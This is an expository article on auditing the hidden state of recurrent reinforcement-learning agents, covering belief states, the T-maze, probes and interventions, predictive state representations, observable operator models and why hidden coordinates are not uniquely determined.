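# Checking what a recurrent agent's hidden state represents

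## Recurrent agents, hidden state and what an audit of it asks

A recurrent agent is a program, usually a neural network, that picks one action at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The vector may hold a few dozen numbers or several thousand, none of them labeled. It contains whatever the agent retains of what it has seen and done during a run, so it is a good place to look for what the agent remembers or expects. An audit of a hidden state tests a stated claim about what the vector represents, using a check that could show the claim to be false.

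### The recurrent update

At step *t* the agent receives an observation $o_t$, and the network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $a_{t-1}$ is the action the agent has just taken. Training settles the function *f*. During a run *f* stays fixed and only *h* changes. A second function then reads $h_t$ alone and turns it into something the agent can act on. In the agents that Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained, the output is one number per action, an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes that action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest number.

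Every run starts from the same initial vector, so $h_t$ is a function of the observations and actions since then. Two runs with different observations or actions may still end in the same vector, in which case no later computation can recover the difference.

Designs differ mainly in how *f* protects old information from new input. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps information in memory cells, and learned gates control when a cell takes in new input, clears its contents or passes them to the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with two gates and no separate cell. A recurrent world model learns to predict future observations and can then run on its own predictions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a design whose state joins a GRU or LSTM vector to a second, randomly sampled vector that represents uncertainty.

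### Partial observability and the T-maze

An agent needs memory when its observations leave something out. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) begin with a robot in an office building. Its sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner. They model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of states *s*, actions *a*, observations *o*, a reward, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from *s* to *s′* after action *a*, and the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of observing *o* on arriving in *s′*. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, but the agent never sees the state itself.

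*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced a very small example, the T-maze. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, where a sign shows which arm holds the treasure. After one step the agent can no longer see the sign, and every square of the corridor looks the same until the junction, where the agent must choose an arm.

Lambrechts and colleagues use a version with a corridor of 50 steps. The agent sees "Up" or "Down" at the start, then "Corridor" 49 times, then "Junction". The correct turn gives a reward of 4, while the wrong turn or bumping into a wall gives -0.1. An agent with no memory can do no better than guess at the junction, for an average undiscounted return of 1.95. Remembering one bit raises that to 4. A fixed window of recent observations helps only if it holds at least 51, because a window of 50 no longer includes the first observation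 when the agent reaches the junction.

Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps and made ten training runs at each length, counting a run as a success if the agent learned to turn correctly more than 80% of the time. The LSTM agents succeeded in every run up to a length of 50 and less often after that. An older recurrent design and a lookup table with one switchable memory bit both began to fail at shorter lengths. An agent that reliably turns the right way must have kept information about the sign in its hidden state through 50 updates, because it has nowhere else to store it. Its behaviour doesn't show what form that information takes.

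### Histories, beliefs and sufficient statistics

The history at step *t* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, $o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t$. It grows with every step. The belief state compresses it into a probability distribution over the environment's possible states, given that history. If *b* is the old belief, and the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

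$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum applies the environment's dynamics to the old belief. The factor *O* then weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival. The other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. If a move would take the agent into an end wall, it stays where it is. The agent starts equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east, and does not see the goal.

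| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After ruling out the goal | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| New belief, rescaled | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The 0.300 for square 2, for instance, is the 0.333 from square 1 times the 0.9 chance that the move succeeds. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although its two observations showed only that the goal was absent.

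The arithmetic is simpler in the T-maze. Each layout starts with probability 0.5. An "Up" sign has probability one in one layout and zero in the other, so observing it makes the belief certain. Each "Corridor" after that is equally probable under both layouts, so the formula leaves the belief about the treasure unchanged. A network, however, has to learn an *f* that preserves this belief through 50 applications.

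A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The history itself is a trivial example, and the belief state is another. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has computed its belief state properly, further data about past actions and observations would add nothing about the current state. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the belief update has the same form as the recurrent update, since both take in the old value, the last action and the new observation. The belief is therefore a natural thing for a trained network to compute, although the exact formula needs *T* and *O*, which the network never receives. Lambrechts and colleagues also measured how much information about the belief their agents' hidden states carry.

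A summary can also be sufficient for one purpose but not another. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an exact belief, together with a known model of the environment, is enough both to predict observations and to choose actions, and adds that a state good enough for prediction need not be good enough for control. In the T-maze, for example, if an agent only walks forward, its position in the corridor predicts every observation after the first but doesn't tell it which way to turn at the junction. The sign alone is enough to act perfectly, though it does not predict when "Junction" will appear. Estimating future reward takes both, because with the discount of 0.98 per step that Lambrechts and colleagues apply, the treasure is worth about 1.46 from the start and 4 from the junction. The information a network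 has to keep depends on what its training rewards, so an auditor may be looking for a complete belief that the agent never needed.

### Three descriptions of one vector

Suppose a trained agent has seen an "Up" sign and now stands at the junction. Its hidden vector might be a record of the past (the sign pointed up), a belief about a hidden cause (the treasure is in the upper arm) or a set of predictions (turning up will give a reward of 4). *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) draws much the same contrast between ways of building a state. In the noise-free maze the three statements are true or false together, so a readout that recovers that one bit supports all three interpretations equally, though a different observation would refute each.

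A record is about the sign, regardless of where the treasure lies. To try to refute the claim that the agent holds a record, an experimenter runs the agent through the same actions twice, once with each sign, and compares the hidden-state vectors at the junction. If the vectors are identical, the agent holds no record.

Because a belief is about the maze, a readout that assigns probability one to the upper arm is wrong if the treasure is in the lower one, whatever the sign showed. Graded beliefs take more runs to check. In a noisy version of the maze, Lambrechts and colleagues replace the agent's chosen move with a random one 30% of the time, which makes its position uncertain. If a readout gives a square probability 0.9, but the agent is there in only half of many such runs, the readout is not the belief. The claim that a readout is the belief also fails if the readout differs between histories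 that warrant the same belief, such as a straight walk down the noise-free corridor and one with three bumps into the wall. Such a readout may instead be a record of the agent's history.

Some designers try to fix in advance what the hidden state represents. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque vector of a recurrent network with two named parts, an estimate and an uncertainty, and lets the agent choose actions from those. The names describe only what the parts are meant to represent, so an audit still has to measure whether the uncertainty is in fact large when the estimate is poor.

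We can refute a false prediction by carrying out the experiment it describes. For example, the agent turns up and receives −0.1, or it walks back to the start, where the sign is visible again, and sees "Down" after a state that implied "Up". No one has to consult the hidden layout, which is the attraction of predictive state representations, models whose whole state is a list of such predictions. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, stress that these models consist entirely of observable quantities.

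A small change to the maze separates the record from the belief and the prediction. If the sign is wrong in one run out of five, the record after an "Up" sign is still "up", but the correct belief in the upper arm is 0.8, and so is the correct probability that a turn up will earn a reward of 4. If an agent trained in this maze has a vector that yields 0.8, it holds more than a bare record. The belief and the prediction still agree, because the prediction follows from the belief by arithmetic, so reading that number can't show which of the two the network holds.

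### Four claims an audit may test

"The hidden state represents the treasure's location" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three criteria from Harding: the state bears information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Together, these lists yield four distinct claims: the information is present, it can be read out simply, the network uses it, and it is correct about the world.

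Most checks use a probe, an intervention or both. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity, such as the direction of the sign, from recorded hidden states. An intervention is a deliberate change to the hidden state, made to see how the outputs change.

**Present.** This is the weakest of the four. Strictly, information about the sign is present if the vectors from "Up" runs and "Down" runs differ reliably, even if only in the last decimal place. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the word vectors inside a language model contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Finding the information there therefore doesn't show what the model has done with it. A recurrent agent has to compress a long history into a fixed number of values, so the information is less certain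 to be present, but presence is still a weak requirement.

A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the hidden values, tests whether the hidden state contains information in an easily usable form. If the probe fails, the information may still be there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages. However, the more complex a probe is, the less its success shows about the hidden state, because a sufficiently powerful probe can perform computations that the network itself never does.

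A probe, however accurate, cannot establish that an agent uses the information the probe reads from its hidden state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) tested a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by switching off different components of the model's internal activity. Switching off components that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Switching off an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random components. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects. Middle-layer activity influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from it, while final-layer activity had no influence although the count was clearly readable.

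Neither of those experiments involved a recurrent agent, and recurrence complicates the test in two ways. First, the obvious intervention, copying the whole hidden vector from an "Up" run into a "Down" run halfway along the corridor, proves almost nothing. The vector is the agent's only memory and the rest of the corridor looks the same in both runs, so the agent is bound to behave as it did in the "Up" run. An informative intervention changes only the part of the vector that supposedly carries the sign. Second, the agent does not need the sign until the junction, so an edit at step 10 may have no visible effect for 40 steps, or may fade before it can have one. For world models, *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that a useful correction persist after the editing stops.

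Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which concerns language models, requires accuracy as well as use. Checking accuracy requires an independent record of the truth, which is available in a simulated maze but often not in the real world. It also requires a readout that the auditor has fixed beforehand. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual system still carries as much information about where things are, but the person reaches to the wrong side.

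Suppose an agent is trained in a T-maze where signs point toward the treasure, and an experimenter then reverses every sign. The agent now turns the wrong way every time, although its hidden state carries as much information about the treasure's location as before. A new probe fitted to runs in the altered maze reads out the location just as accurately, and interventions show that the agent still uses what it stored. The experimenter can detect the error with a probe only by keeping the one from the original maze unchanged and comparing its output with the treasure's actual position.

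## State defined by predictions of tests

In the altered T-maze, the experimenter could detect the agent's error only with a readout chosen beforehand. A predictive state representation (PSR) has a built-in readout because its state is a list of predictions. Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced PSRs in 2001, and Singh and colleagues later derived them again from a single infinite matrix. A PSR need not be a neural network, but it is relevant to auditing one because it specifies exactly what a hidden state must contain to predict the outcome of every possible experiment in an environment.

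### Tests and their predictions

A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, $t = a^1o^1a^2o^2\cdots a^no^n$. It succeeds if the agent takes the actions in order and receives exactly those observations. An agent three steps up the T-maze's corridor could, for instance, walk back three times, and the test might require it to see "Corridor", "Corridor" and then "Up". The prediction of a test after history *h* is

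$$P(t \mid h) = \frac{P(ht)}{P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the observations in *h* if the agent takes the actions in *h*, and *ht* is the history followed by the test. The formula takes the actions as given, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent is to choose them. The walk back to the sign has prediction 1 after an "Up" sign and 0 after a "Down" sign, even for an agent that never turns round.

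The word "test" comes from *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (Rivest and Schapire, 1994), which describes a robot exploring an unknown deterministic machine. Its tests are simpler, each consisting of a sequence of actions followed by one yes-or-no sensation. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state of the machine, and the number of classes of equivalent tests is the machine's diversity. In one example, the machine is a register of *n* bits, and the robot sees only the leftmost bit but can flip it or rotate the register in either direction. The register has $2^n$ states, but the result of every test is the value of one bit or its complement, so the diversity is only $2n$. With ten bits, the robot has 20 test results to keep track of, while the register has 1,024 states.

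A robot that knows the current answer to one test in each class can predict everything the machine will do. To update the answers after action *b*, it replaces the answer to each test *t* with the previous answer to "*b*, then *t*". Rivest and Schapire used this representation to infer a machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on a MicroVax computer. PSRs also track the answers to tests, but they allow random outcomes, and their tests check every observation along the way.

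### The float/reset environment

Littman and Sutton illustrate PSRs with a system that occupies one of five squares in a row and starts in the rightmost one. The action *f* (float) moves the system one square left or right with equal probability, but a move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The action *r* (reset) sends it to the rightmost square. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when it is already in the rightmost square, and 0 otherwise.

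Only the observation after a reset is uncertain. A second reset immediately after the first always gives 1. After one float, the system has either moved left or bumped into the wall, so the probability that a reset gives 1 is 0.5. The probability is still 0.5 after two floats, then 0.375 after three or four and 0.3125 after five or six. It keeps falling after every second float toward 0.2, the value when the system is equally likely to be in any of the five squares.

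A belief state over the five squares can reproduce these numbers, but a fixed window of recent steps can't. Once the system has floated for longer than the window, the window contains only floats and zeros, while the correct probability is still changing.

### The system-dynamics matrix

Singh and colleagues start from a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, where each entry is the prediction of that test after that history. The table is infinite in both directions. A corner of it for float/reset looks like this, with f0r1 standing for "float, see 0, reset, see 1":

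| History | f0 | r0 | r1 | f0r1 | f0f0r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| f0f0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| f0f0f0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| f0f0f0r0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They call it the system-dynamics matrix. Since it contains the probability of everything anyone could observe, they treat it as the system itself and consider anything that can generate it a model.

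Many of its columns are redundant. For example, the r1 column is the f0 column minus the r0 column, because a reset must show either 0 or 1. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Singh and colleagues call the rank of this matrix the system's linear dimension. For float/reset it is 5, although the matrix has infinitely many different rows, one for each number of floats since the last reset.

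The rank of the system-dynamics matrix can't exceed the number of states in any POMDP that models the system. Suppose a POMDP has *k* states, and let *U* be the matrix with one row per state and one column per test, where each entry is the probability that the test would succeed if the system were in that state. After any history, the prediction for a test is the average of the *k* entries in its column, weighted by the belief state. The system-dynamics matrix is therefore the product *BU*, where the rows of *B* are the belief states for all histories. Since *B* has *k* columns and *U* has *k* rows, the product has rank at most *k*.

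### Core tests, readout and update

If the rank is *k*, some set of *k* tests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ has independent columns, and the column of every other test is a weighted sum of those. These are core tests, and the state of a linear PSR is the row vector of their predictions, $p(h) = [P(q_1 \mid h), \ldots, P(q_k \mid h)]$. For each test *t* there is then a column of weights $m_t$ such that

$$P(t \mid h) = p(h)\,m_t$$

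for every history. The weights depend on the test alone, so two histories with the same *p(h)* have the same predictions for every test, however long. That makes *p(h)* a sufficient statistic.

When the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, the new prediction of each core test is

$$P(q_i \mid hao) = \frac{P(aoq_i \mid h)}{P(ao \mid h)} = \frac{p(h)\,m_{aoq_i}}{p(h)\,m_{ao}}$$

The update rule divides the old prediction of a longer test, which begins with the step the agent has just taken, by the old probability of the observation that occurred. Like the belief update and the recurrent update, it needs only the old state, the action and the observation. A finite set of weights is enough to run it, and a modeller can apply them repeatedly to recover the prediction of any test in the infinite matrix.

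The choice of core tests isn't unique, and some choices are better than others when the predictions are approximate. If two columns are independent but nearly equal, the weights that depend on their difference are large and magnify small errors. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same rank condition for tasks of fixed length, with a separate matrix at each time step. It allows more core tests than the rank requires and explicitly assumes that small errors in the core tests' probabilities do not grow much in the rest of the model. An auditor who reads core predictions, with some error, from a hidden state needs a similar assumption before inferring anything about other tests.

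### Finding core tests from a POMDP

Littman and Sutton proved that any environment with a finite POMDP has a linear PSR with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. Their proof is also a recipe for finding the tests. For each test *t* they define an outcome vector *u(t)*, which lists the probability that the test succeeds from each state. The empty test always succeeds, so its vector is all ones. Putting one more step at the front of a test gives

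$$u(aot) = T^a O^{a,o}\, u(t)$$

where $T^a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action *a*, and $O^{a,o}$ is a diagonal matrix holding the probability of observation *o* in each state on arrival.

The search begins with the empty test and extends it by adding each possible action-observation pair to the front. It keeps an extended test if the test's outcome vector is not a weighted sum of the vectors of tests already kept, and then extends that test in the same way. With *n* states, at most *n* vectors can be independent, so the search must stop, and no test it keeps is longer than *n* steps.

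Longer tests add nothing new, because the formula for *u(aot)* is linear in *u(t)*. If *u(t)* is a weighted sum of core vectors, then *u(aot)* is the same weighted sum of the vectors for one-step extensions of core tests. The search has already shown that each of those vectors is a weighted sum of core vectors, so *u(aot)* is too. Repeating the argument covers tests of every length. Multiplying an outcome vector by the belief state gives the test's prediction, so every prediction is a weighted sum of the core tests' predictions, with the same weights.

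In float/reset, the search keeps the first five tests below. The columns give their success probabilities from each square, with square 5 on the right.

| Test | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f0r0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f0f0r0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| f0f0f0r0 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
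| f0f0f0f0r0 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Extensions that begin with a reset add nothing, because a reset erases the difference between squares. The test r0f0r0, for example, is always exactly half as likely to succeed as r0. The sixth test in the table is the next candidate, and it too is redundant:

$$P(\text{f0f0f0f0r0}) = 0.25\,P(\text{f0}) - 0.0625\,P(\text{r0}) + 0.75\,P(\text{f0f0r0})$$

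This holds for every column of the table. For square 3, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.75. For square 5, where the system is immediately after a reset, it is 0.25 − 0 + 0.375 = 0.625.

The update after a float uses only this relation. A float always shows 0, so the denominator is 1 and each new prediction is the old prediction of the same test with f0 in front. The new value for r0 is the old value for f0r0, and so on down the list to the last test, which requires the formula. In the order of the table, the state right after a reset is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.625). After one float it is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.625, 0.625). The formula for a second float gives 0.25 − 0.03125 + 0.46875 = 0.6875, so the state becomes (1, 0.5, 0.625, 0.625, 0.6875). The last number is 1 − 0.3125, as it should be for a reset after five floats in all. A reset returns the state to its starting values whichever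 observation it produces.

Littman and Sutton printed the right coefficients but attached the first two to the wrong tests, r0 and f0r0 instead of f0 and r0. Right after a reset, their version gives 0 − 0.03125 + 0.375 = 0.34375, but the true probability is 0.625. The mistake is easy to miss because their version gives correct answers from the three leftmost squares. It doesn't affect the theorem. Singh and colleagues use a different set of five core tests, which all end in r1, and their update is correct. The two state vectors contain different numbers but imply the same prediction for every test.

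### Two tests and a nonlinear update

Five predictions are the minimum only for a linear readout. Littman and Sutton observe that the predictions of r1 and f0r1 are enough if the update may be nonlinear. These two predictions are always successive terms of the series 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, and no successive pair occurs twice. For example, the pair (0.5, 0.375) occurs only after two floats. The pair therefore determines the number of floats since the last reset, and that number determines every other prediction.

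This method depends on knowing where the system started. If it could start on any square, squares 1 and 2 both give the pair (0, 0), but the test f0f0f0r1 has probability 0 from square 1 and 0.125 from square 2.

The saving can be much larger. Singh and colleagues cite a *k*-bit version of the rotating register for which a POMDP needs $2^k$ states and a linear PSR needs $2^k$ core tests, while a nonlinear PSR needs only $k+1$. PSR tests can check several bits in succession. If the bits are independent, the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the single-bit probabilities, which a linear readout of those probabilities can't compute. Rivest and Schapire's tests check only the observation at the end of the sequence, so $2n$ answers could describe the register.

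A recurrent network can use such a shortcut because its update is nonlinear. If a network learned to store only the predictions of r1 and f0r1, a linear probe for the third prediction, f0f0r1, would fail even though the two stored numbers determine it. A linear rule fitted exactly to the first three pairs gives 0.344 for the fourth, but the correct value is 0.3125. So if linear probes failed to find all five core predictions, that would not prove that the network's state is insufficient.

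### Systems that no finite POMDP can model

The theorem allows a linear PSR to be smaller than the smallest POMDP, and in some cases no finite POMDP exists. The standard example comes from *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000). Observable operator models (OOMs) are the other forerunner of PSRs. As defined in that paper, they describe systems without actions and generalise the hidden Markov model (HMM), which is a POMDP with only one action.

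An OOM has a state vector *w* whose entries add up to one, and a matrix $\tau_a$ for each symbol *a* that the system can produce. The probability that the next symbol is *a* is the sum of the entries of $\tau_a w$. If *a* occurs, dividing $\tau_a w$ by that sum gives the new state. An HMM works the same way, but its *w* is a belief state, whose entries are probabilities and so can't be negative. Jaeger drops that restriction and requires only that every sequence of symbols have a nonnegative probability.

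His example, which he calls a probability clock, has two symbols and a state of three numbers. The matrix for *a* turns the state by one radian about the first axis and halves its length:

$$\tau_a = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \cos 1 & \sin 1 \\ 0 & -\sin 1 & \cos 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol *b* returns the state to its starting point, (0.75, 0, 0.25). During a run of *a*'s, the probability of another *a* rises and falls in a cycle of about 6.3 steps. Its first seven values are 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.60.

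No finite HMM can reproduce the clock's behaviour. The beliefs of such an HMM would be mixtures of a finite number of certainties, so in the clock's three-dimensional space they would fill a region whose cross-section is a polygon. Each symbol would have to map this region into itself. Symbol *a* rotates the cross-section by one radian without changing its area, so the rotated polygon would have to cover the original exactly, with corners landing on corners. Because the polygon has finitely many corners, repeated rotation would eventually return one of them to its starting point. This is impossible because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. If the angle is instead a *k*th of a full turn, an HMM does exist but needs at least *k* states. For a rotation of one thousandth of a turn, it would need at least 1,000 states, while the OOM would still use three numbers.

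Linear PSRs can model more systems than POMDPs can, which Singh and colleagues attribute to PSR parameters being allowed to be negative. But a POMDP can still model some systems whose linear PSR has a negative parameter. Float/reset, for example, has a weight of −0.0625, and a POMDP with five states can model it.

Without the restriction, an OOM's matrices may produce a negative probability after a long sequence, which non-negative matrices can't do. Jaeger had no general procedure for ruling this out. In *An improved probability clock* (2012), he acknowledged that his own example, with its original starting point, yields negative "probabilities" for some rotation angles, and that this had gone unnoticed for years. With an angle of 3 radians, for example, the probability of another *a* after twelve in a row comes out as 1.125, which leaves −0.125 for *b*. The original angle of one radian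 is valid, and starting from (0.9, 0, 0.1) makes every angle valid.

The clock's three coordinates are not probabilities, but Jaeger shows that a linear change of coordinates turns them into the probabilities that the next two symbols will be *aa*, that they will be *ab*, and that the next symbol will be *b*. At the start, these probabilities are 0.218, 0.329 and 0.452. He calls a model in this form interpretable. For systems without actions, Singh and colleagues prove that OOMs of dimension *k* and linear PSRs with *k* core tests can model exactly the same systems.

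Jaeger's interpretable models for systems with actions require all the events in the state to share a single sequence of actions, and Singh and colleagues give a four-state environment that such models can't represent. From the first state, either action leads at random to one of the other three, and the observation reveals which. The next step always leads back to the first state, and on that step action *a* produces a special observation only from the second state, and action *b* only from the third. Tests of *a* alone can't distinguish the third state from the fourth, and tests of *b* alone can't distinguish the second from the fourth. Longer tests don't help because the system has already returned to the first state. A PSR can include tests of both actions, so an experimenter checking its state must try *a* on some runs and *b* on others.

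### Predictive states in trained networks

Networks can learn such states without being trained specifically to do so. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained LSTMs, GRUs, simpler recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol of three random processes. The first has an ordinary three-state HMM. The second, the Bloch Walk, has no finite HMM, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it exactly. The third, the Moon process, has neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum model, but it does have a three-dimensional linear model. *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process with finite memory* (2022) gives families of such processes. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the state.

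Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map from each network's internal activity to the state of the smallest exact model. They compared the angles between pairs of recovered states with the angles between the corresponding true states. The angles matched with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00 for both LSTMs and transformers on all three processes. When they instead tried to recover beliefs from an HMM-style approximation that remembers the last three symbols, $R^2$ fell to between 0.36 and 0.56 on the two processes without a finite HMM. Untrained networks with random weights gave poor fits.

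In the T-maze, a belief and a prediction always agreed, so reading one number could not show which the agent represented. Here, an exact finite vector of predictions exists, but no exact belief over a finite set of hidden states does. The result still doesn't show that the network stores the state of a quantum bit in particular. Thon and Jaeger (2015), in *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations*, prove that two minimal linear models of the same system differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates. If one linear map recovers the quantum state from the network, another can therefore recover a list of core-test predictions equally well.

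### What "grounded" means

Littman and Sutton describe PSRs as "grounded in data". Each component of a PSR's state is the probability that a test will succeed, so experimental results could contradict it.

One trial can refute a prediction of 0 or 1. Right after a reset, the state gives r1 a probability of 1, so a second reset that shows 0 refutes that prediction. Testing a prediction of 0.5 requires repeated trials from the same history. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials, each time resetting the system, floating once and resetting again. If the prediction of 0.5 is correct, the final reset should show 1 in about 50 trials. A count of 70 would be strong evidence against it. Repeated trials would also expose the misprinted float/reset formula, since they would give a frequency near 0.625 instead of the formula's 0.344.

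Belief states lack this property. Suppose a modeller splits the middle square of float/reset into two squares that behave identically. The belief state now has six components, and the modeller can divide the middle square's probability between the two squares in any proportion without changing the prediction of any test. An experimenter can still check the belief indirectly, by combining it with *T* and *O* to predict observations, but no experiment can determine how the probability divides between the two squares. The coordinates of an OOM before conversion have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues call such models, when built for systems with actions, "not verifiable", meaning that their states have no direct basis in the data the system produces.

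Grounding also applies only to the state, not the weights. The weight of −0.0625 in the float/reset update isn't the probability of anything, and an experimenter can test it only through the predictions it helps produce.

A recurrent network's hidden values are usually ungrounded in this sense. An auditor can ground a claim about them by choosing a fixed readout for each core test and comparing its output with how often the test succeeds. In float/reset this takes four readouts, because f0 always succeeds. If all four are exact after every history, the hidden state determines the prediction of every other test, so the auditor doesn't have to check those separately. The auditor does need to know that the linear dimension is 5, which is easy to establish from the POMDP but much harder from only a sample of data.

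*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a reason to expect the information to be present in a capable agent. It measures the regret of agents that bet on the outcomes of tests, meaning how far they fall short of the best possible result. If an agent's memory merges histories that require different predictions, some regret is unavoidable, so an agent with low average regret on a suitable range of bets must keep those histories apart. The theorem guarantees only that the hidden vectors differ, which is the weakest of the four claims an audit may test. The agent's choices may also reveal little about its probabilities. An agent that accepts an even-odds bet on a test must put the test's chance of success above one half, but it would make the same choice at 0.6 as at 0.9. The paper proves that even perfect play on even-odds bets does not, in general, determine the predictive state, whereas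 perfect play on bets with suitable thresholds does.

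## What observations can and cannot settle about a hidden state

With a fixed readout for each core test, an auditor can check a hidden state against experiments, but some questions about the state stay open. A few would remain even with unlimited data, because two different descriptions fit every possible observation. Others remain because the experiments require too many resources or because the agent never takes the actions that would answer them.

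### Arbitrary coordinates

Take a network whose update and output are both linear:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input. For any invertible matrix *A*, another network can carry $g_t = A h_t$ instead. Its weights are $AWA^{-1}$, $AU$ and $CA^{-1}$. The extra factors cancel, so the two networks give the same output after every history.

Suppose the first network plays the T-maze with two hidden numbers. One is +1 after an "Up" sign and −1 after a "Down" sign, and the other counts steps. Each step adds (0, 1), *W* is the identity, and the output is the first number, with a positive value meaning "turn up". Now let

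$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the new network each step adds (1, 1), and the output is the first number minus the second.

| Situation | Original vector | New vector | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up", 3 steps | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | 1 |
| "Down", 3 steps | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| "Up", 5 steps | (1, 5) | (7, 6) | 1 |

The two networks behave identically, but the first number stores the sign only in the original. The distances between vectors also differ. In the original network, the two vectors at step 3 are 2 apart, as are the two "Up" vectors, while in the new network these distances are about 4.5 and 2.8. Closeness between vectors is therefore weak evidence that a network treats two situations alike.

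When a hidden state *h* could equally be written as *g* = *Ah*, with *A* an invertible matrix, it is best to make claims about readouts rather than individual coordinates. If applying the weights *c* to *h* gives a prediction, applying $cA^{-1}$ to *g* gives the same prediction, so an experiment that refutes the claim about one readout also refutes the claim about the other.

Nonlinear networks also have less freedom than this. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, study networks that apply one fixed curve, such as tanh, to each hidden number separately. Mixing two numbers before applying tanh gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so most choices of *A* don't produce a network of this kind. For the continuous-time version, *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves that, outside exceptional cases, two networks with identical behaviour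 have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and the sign of each. This result fixes the axes of the hidden state but doesn't establish what any of them represents.

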